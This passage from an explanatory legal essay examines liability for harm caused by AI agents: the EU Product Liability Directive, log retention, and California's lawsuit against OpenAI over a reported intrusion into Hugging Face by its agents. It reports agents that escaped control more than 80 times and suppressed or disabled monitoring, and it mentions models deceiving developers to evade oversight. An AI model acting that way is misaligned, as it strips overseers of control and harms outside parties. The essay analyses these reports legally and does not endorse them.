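The second European law, the revised Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024), is about compensation. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even when they are not at fault, and it expressly counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Many summaries still give 9 December, the date in the original text, which a correction changed in May. A company that sells another firm's agent under its own name also counts as a manufacturer.

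The directive does not cover the 48,000 euros. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts these harms with money lost by agents, which falls outside the directive. JPMorgan Chase warned customers on 13 October that they bear the losses if they give an agent their login.

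Suppose a family buys an assistant from company A to tidy its computer. A's orchestrator passes the job to an agent from company B, and the family's photographs disappear. Under the directive, the family must prove that the product was defective, that they lost the photographs, and that the defect caused the loss. A product is defective if it is less safe than a person is entitled to expect, and a court may consider how it will foreseeably interact with other products.

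A is liable as the manufacturer. B is also liable if its agent was a defective component that A integrated, connected, or let someone else connect. Srinivasan points out that product law assumes fixed components, whereas an orchestrator may choose B's agent mid-task. A could argue that it never picked B, but the directive also covers connections that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to", and a company that builds an orchestrator to choose other agents has arguably consented to whichever ones it chooses. No court has had the chance to rule on this.

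If both are liable, the family can collect everything from A, and A can seek compensation from B under national law. A can't avoid liability by pointing to a third party's contribution or by excluding it in its terms of sale. A can agree in advance not to seek compensation from B if B is a small software company, which protects start-ups from claims by their larger customers.

These rules partly address Matthias's worry about machines that change after they leave the factory. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software or updates still within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence in some cases.

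### What a missing log costs

Suppose the family asks the court to order A to hand over the trace. If the family has shown that its claim is plausible, A must disclose the relevant evidence it has. If A refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If that kind of defect typically destroys files, the court also presumes that it caused the loss. A can rebut both presumptions, but only with evidence.

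It's less clear what happens if A never made a log. The duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so A could argue that it has withheld nothing. That might defeat the first presumption, which would reward A for keeping no records. But the directive also requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Without a log, A would then have no evidence to rebut that presumption or to recover its money from B.

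Legal deadlines make this worse. A claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the right to compensation can last ten years from the product's sale, or 25 for some hidden injuries. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months. A company can therefore delete its logs in compliance with the AI Act and need them two years later for a claim under another European law.

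In the United States, a party that can expect a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence. If the party carelessly loses electronic records after that point, a federal court can order measures to undo the harm to the other side. The court can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. For the invoice company, the duty to preserve evidence would in practice begin when the supplier's letter arrives. The company should switch off automatic deletion of the transcripts in the payment's trace that day, including the transcript of reader run 88.

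Air Canada argued that its contract terms barred Moffatt's claim, but the tribunal dismissed the argument because the airline didn't provide a copy of the relevant sections, according to Foster & Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*. Companies that invest in detailed traces of their agents' actions should also be ready to produce the contract terms they rely on.

### The directive that Europe withdrew

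Neither European law helps a business that somebody else's agents have harmed. Hugging Face would get nothing under the Product Liability Directive, because it's a company. The directive also exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, and most of the agents in the July intrusion ran on an unreleased research model.

The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault, which businesses could also have used. It would have reduced the evidence claimants needed, let courts request evidence from AI providers, and presumed causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission thought the governments were unlikely to agree on the proposal, and one of the European Parliament's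 committees called it premature and unnecessary. The Commission then formally withdrew it in October 2025, according to Parliament's *AI liability directive* page.

The intrusion revived the argument, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a debate that now extends to harm during testing, before a company sells anything. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover testing and development, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook, with parts of it not yet in force. That is a fair point about regulation in general, but it doesn't resolve the question of liability, because the AI Act tells companies what to do and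 lets authorities fine them without giving victims a claim for compensation. National negligence laws do give victims a claim, subject to each country's rules of proof.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The most important agent case so far doesn't depend on which agent did what. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities and a hundred "Does", the standard placeholders for defendants the plaintiff can't identify yet. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mentions hundreds of agents acting together, but alleges wrongdoing by OpenAI. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

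The complaint alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. Unfair competition in California includes misleading the public, and this claim concerns OpenAI's assurances that it tested its models under strict control. Public nuisance covers activities that endanger a whole community. It's an awkward fit for software, but it means the state doesn't have to connect each harm to a particular act.

The emphasis on foreseeability is well chosen, because AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted alone but lets them argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. OpenAI let the evaluation continue after the 27 June alert, which is strong evidence against that argument. Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging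 Face hack*).

Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, make it give up profits from the disputed practices, and restore money that others lost. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. The total depends on what counts as one violation. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents were a violation, each defendant would pay $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. In deception cases, though, California courts have counted violations by the number of victims or misleading messages, which could make the total much larger because OpenAI has so many users.

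OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards, and a new framework for detecting agents that depart from the company's instructions. The first point doesn't help much as a defence, because if every lab knew that its agents might break out, the attack was easier to foresee. The reports help more because they weaken the charge that OpenAI hid what happened, though OpenAI published them only after the attack. The case is at its earliest stage, and the complaint's claims are still allegations.

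The two sides also disagree about records. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Even a complete log is no use to outsiders who can't get it. Pennsylvania's attorney general has joined a coalition of 15 states that is demanding more transparency, in a notice that says OpenAI "released" the experimental model. OpenAI had not released it, which matters wherever liability begins with placing a product on the market.

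Reporting laws might have brought some of these incidents to light earlier, but fewer than one would hope. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Most of the 80 incidents probably didn't meet either standard. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Neither law covers the invoice company, because it doesn't develop frontier models.

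### Strict liability or fault

Lawmakers writing rules for agent chains have to choose either strict liability or fault-based liability as a starting point. Under strict liability, the company that deploys the agents pays for the harm they do, even if it wasn't careless. Under a fault-based rule, each company along the chain pays only if it was careless, usually in proportion to its share of the fault.

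The best argument for strict liability is that agent workflows tend to leave no proof of fault. Suppose an invoice workflow has a 20 percent chance each year of taking 48,000 euros from an outsider. A check that costs 2,000 euros a year would reduce that chance to 2 percent. This would cut the expected harm from 9,600 euros a year to 960, so the check is clearly worth having.

If victims could always prove that the check was missing, a fault-based rule would be enough. The company would pay an average of 9,600 euros a year without the check, but only the check's cost of 2,000 euros with it. If poor logs let victims prove it in only one case in five, the company would pay an average of 1,920 euros a year without the check, making it slightly cheaper to leave the check out. Under strict liability, the company would pay an average of 9,600 euros a year without the check and 2,960 with it, however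 bad its logs were, as long as victims could show that the money went through its workflow. The company would also have a reason to keep good logs, because it would need them to recover money from its suppliers.

The best argument for holding deployers liable only when they are at fault is that they often can't fix the problem. Suppose a developer's model has a hidden flaw that makes it accept forged invoices. Under strict liability, thousands of deployers would each pay for a small loss, and none would have access to the model. They could in theory claim the money back from the developer, but a small company accepts the developer's standard terms, which may limit liability to a few months' fees. The developer then has little reason to fix the flaw, even though it could do so once for everybody. Strict liability also makes careful deployers pay for losses that no reasonable check would have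 stopped, and some of them will decide not to use agents that would have done more good than harm.

Each argument is right about a different kind of loss, and the two sides disagree mostly about which kind is more common. The deployer is responsible for the missing ownership check and for most of the faults in the invoice case. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no separate deployer, since OpenAI built, ran and supervised them. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

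Lawmakers can also combine the two. The Product Liability Directive lets an injured person collect without proving fault and leaves the companies to divide the liability among themselves. Srinivasan suggests three rules for agents from several companies: joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. Proportional shares are the fairest in principle but require the most complete trace. The presumption requires the least, and it puts the burden of proof on a company that can at least record every job its orchestrator assigns. It would be harsh on a developer whose customer had rewritten the orchestrator's instructions, so the developer should also keep a copy of the rewritten instructions. Srinivasan would also require every hand-over to be logged with the agent, its instructions,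 its output and its developer, which would make any of the three rules work better.

Until lawmakers act, companies will divide responsibility mostly by contract. Baker Botts recommends checking vendors, documenting deployments and allocating responsibility clearly. The invoice company's contract with a payments firm should settle who pays when a run sends money to the wrong account, who must prove what, how long each side keeps its records, and how quickly it must hand them over. It could also include liability firebreaks. The contract doesn't bind anyone who hasn't signed it, and a promise to pay helps only if the company that made it can afford to pay.

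Insurance can back such a promise, but the company should check whether the policy covers what its agents do. Policies against crime often have a separate, lower limit for payments that a fraudster tricks an employee into making. Because a payer run isn't an employee, the insurer may say that nobody was tricked. Agents are also difficult for insurers to cover, because insurers depend on losses that mostly arrive one at a time. Thousands of customers may use the same model, and a flaw in it could cost them all money in the same week. The European Commission's first evaluation of the Product Liability Directive, due by December 2030, must examine whether companies can get insurance for liability under the directive.
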